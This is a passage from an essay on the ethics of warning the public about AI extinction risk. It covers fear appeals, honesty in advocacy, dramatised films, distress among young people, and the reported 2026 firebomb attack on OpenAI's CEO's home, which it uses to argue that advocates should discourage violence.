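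Soares is probably right that hiding one's main concern makes people suspicious. But Schneider was right that honesty about uncertainty can make advocates less persuasive, since experiments show that confident advisers persuade people who can't check the advisers' track record.

### The criticism from public health

Health campaigners have argued about deliberately frightening people for much longer than AI advocates have. Hastings, Stead and Webb (2004), in *Fear appeals in social marketing*, criticised the dominance of fear in campaigns that use advertising methods for the public good. They pointed out that laboratory studies force people to look at a message, measure its effects soon afterwards and rely heavily on students. The few studies of real campaigns usually found weaker effects and some unintended harm.

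Critics object that fear-based messages can leave the people most at risk chronically anxious, make others complacent because the messages aren't aimed at them, and increase inequality because better-off people are more likely to respond. The second objection applies less to AI, since extinction would affect everyone. The third may apply more, because a lawyer who worries about AI can write to legislators she knows or donate to a campaign, while someone with two jobs and no savings may be able to do little except worry.

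Hastings and colleagues suggested alternatives such as rewarding good behaviour, humour and, for younger audiences, irony. Advocates could praise a company that lets outside evaluators in, but a joke about human extinction could make the danger seem unreal.

Some ethicists go further and reject fear appeals outright. Clinical Correlations' *Ethical Considerations on the Use of Fear in Public Health Campaigns* describes this duty-based view, which holds that causing anxiety is wrong whatever society gains. By that standard, it would be wrong to warn a village about a flood. A more reasonable concern, listed in the University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns*, is that campaigns expose many people to disturbing messages without their consent. Unlike someone who buys a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, someone who sees those words on a bus hasn't chosen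 to read about extinction, so the advertiser has more reason to be restrained.

### Three hard cases

A television guest who says there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone is giving a personal judgement, but without any explanation it sounds like a measurement. Hubinger made clear that his estimate was a judgement by writing "I personally think", but a British headline reduced his post to "10% Chance of Extinction". Many viewers would take the figure differently if they knew how widely researchers disagree. The guest could say, "I'd put it above 10 per cent, but that's a judgement, and other experts go much lower or much higher." This takes a few seconds, so lack of time doesn't justify leaving it out. The same standard applies to a guest who says the risk is zero.

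The second case is an advocate who mainly fears extinction but campaigns on jobs and children because people find them more compelling. The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed that persuasion in a democracy should not use reasons the persuader doesn't accept or emotions she doesn't share. The advocate would pass this test if she cares about unemployment, even if it isn't her greatest fear, but would fail if she privately expects AI to make everyone rich. Soares is stricter. He calls it cowardly for someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger to talk only about terrorists making bioweapons, and considers such talk "useless at best".

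It also matters whether the law would deliver what the campaign promises. If parents support age checks on chatbots to protect their children, they get what they wanted, whatever the campaigners' other motives. But if campaigners advertise a limit on the size of AI models as a way to save jobs, knowing that it won't, they trick the workers who support it for that reason, even if the limit would reduce the risk of extinction. Campaigners should also give their main reason when someone asks. Soares suggests telling a senator frankly what one believes and then working together where interests overlap, which seems honest and practical.

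In the third case, a donor pays for a frightening film about AI that is accurate in spirit but not in detail. Audiences expect drama to play on their emotions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may not be wrong. But this donor wants to change what viewers believe about the real world, and many British cinema-goers couldn't tell the science from the fiction after watching *The Day After Tomorrow*. So she can't fully excuse the inaccuracies by saying it's only a film.

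Inaccuracies matter much more when they mislead viewers about the danger, either by showing an AI do something impossible or by giving a false idea of how to stop it. Inventing a heroine or squeezing a year into a week doesn't mislead anyone in this way. HBO's *Chernobyl* contains both kinds of inaccuracy. It combined many Soviet scientists into one fictional woman and explained this at the end of the series, but it presented an impossible four-megaton explosion as a real threat. Its writer, Craig Mazin, also discussed his choices in a companion podcast, which resembles Schneider's advice to publish the details somewhere. The donor could do the same, and say who paid for the film. But if the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is in dispute, the "spirit" her film is supposed to be true to is also in dispute.

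### Distress among the young

There is little evidence on how many young people are distressed by the idea that AI will kill them, but there is more on distress about climate change. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-nine per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45 per cent said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Those who believed governments were failing to respond tended to be more distressed.

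The survey can't show how much of this came from warnings, because many respondents had lived through floods or heatwaves. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so a teenager who fears one has almost certainly learned the fear from other people. People who warn about AI are therefore more responsible for the distress they cause, even if they are right about the danger.

Distress alone doesn't justify withholding a warning. A 17-year-old choosing a career has as much claim as an adult to know what the people building AI expect, and may feel betrayed to learn that adults hid it. But a campaign doesn't need to show advertisements about human extinction to ten-year-olds, who can't vote and can do little with the information. Before *The Day After*, ABC distributed viewers' guides and warned parents about the film. Advocates who speak in schools could similarly warn teachers in advance, explain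 the disagreement among experts and describe what people are doing to reduce the risk.

### Threats and violence

According to the authorities, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, setting an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, he allegedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. No injuries were reported. According to the federal complaint, he had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction" (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026).

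Prosecutors allege that he travelled to San Francisco to kill, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Local News Matters (2026) reports that officers found a document called "Your Last Warning", which allegedly advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors and listed names and addresses. Federal agents said they were investigating the attack as domestic terrorism, according to ABC13's *Texas man charged after allegedly throwing explosive at OpenAI CEO's California home* (2026). Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel, in case he had had help.

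The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's San Francisco home pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. After a hearing in July, his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the incident and was now receiving treatment, and she accused the district attorney of oversimplifying the facts (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). No trial had yet tested either side's account.

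If the prosecutors are right about his writings, he feared extinction and connected that fear with AI companies. That would not show whose warnings had influenced him, or whether he would have become violent without them. He could have heard about extinction from someone other than campaigners, because Altman himself had signed the 2023 statement on the subject.

Most Americans worry about AI, and hardly any of them turn to violence. But if a message reaches 100 million people and moves just one in 50 million to violence, it produces two attackers. Anyone addressing an audience that large should expect it to include a few unstable people.

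Someone who warns truthfully and opposes violence is not to blame for an attack in the way that the attacker or an inciter is. Under American law since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish a speaker for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is meant to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. People who issue warnings should be more careful than the law requires, because some of the harm is foreseeable.

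Advocates should also answer the argument an attacker might make, that killing a few executives is justified if it saves eight billion people. The killings would very probably save nobody. The company would appoint a new chief executive, its competitors would carry on, and governments would start to treat peaceful advocates as a security threat. Also, nobody is certain enough of the catastrophe to claim self-defence. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban. He was writing about states and has rejected violence by individuals, but people who encounter the idea second-hand can easily miss the difference, so advocates who use such language need to explain it every time.

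Other precautions are easy to take. Campaigners can criticise a company's decisions without calling its staff murderers or publishing where they live, and can give frightened people something lawful to do. They can also report threats. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after learning that someone formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI might want to harm them. Stop AI said that he had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence, and that it had expelled him and alerted the police. This account of his intentions is the group's, not a court's. Stop AI could raise the alarm because its members knew him personally, but an author with a million readers can't tell which of them is becoming dangerous.
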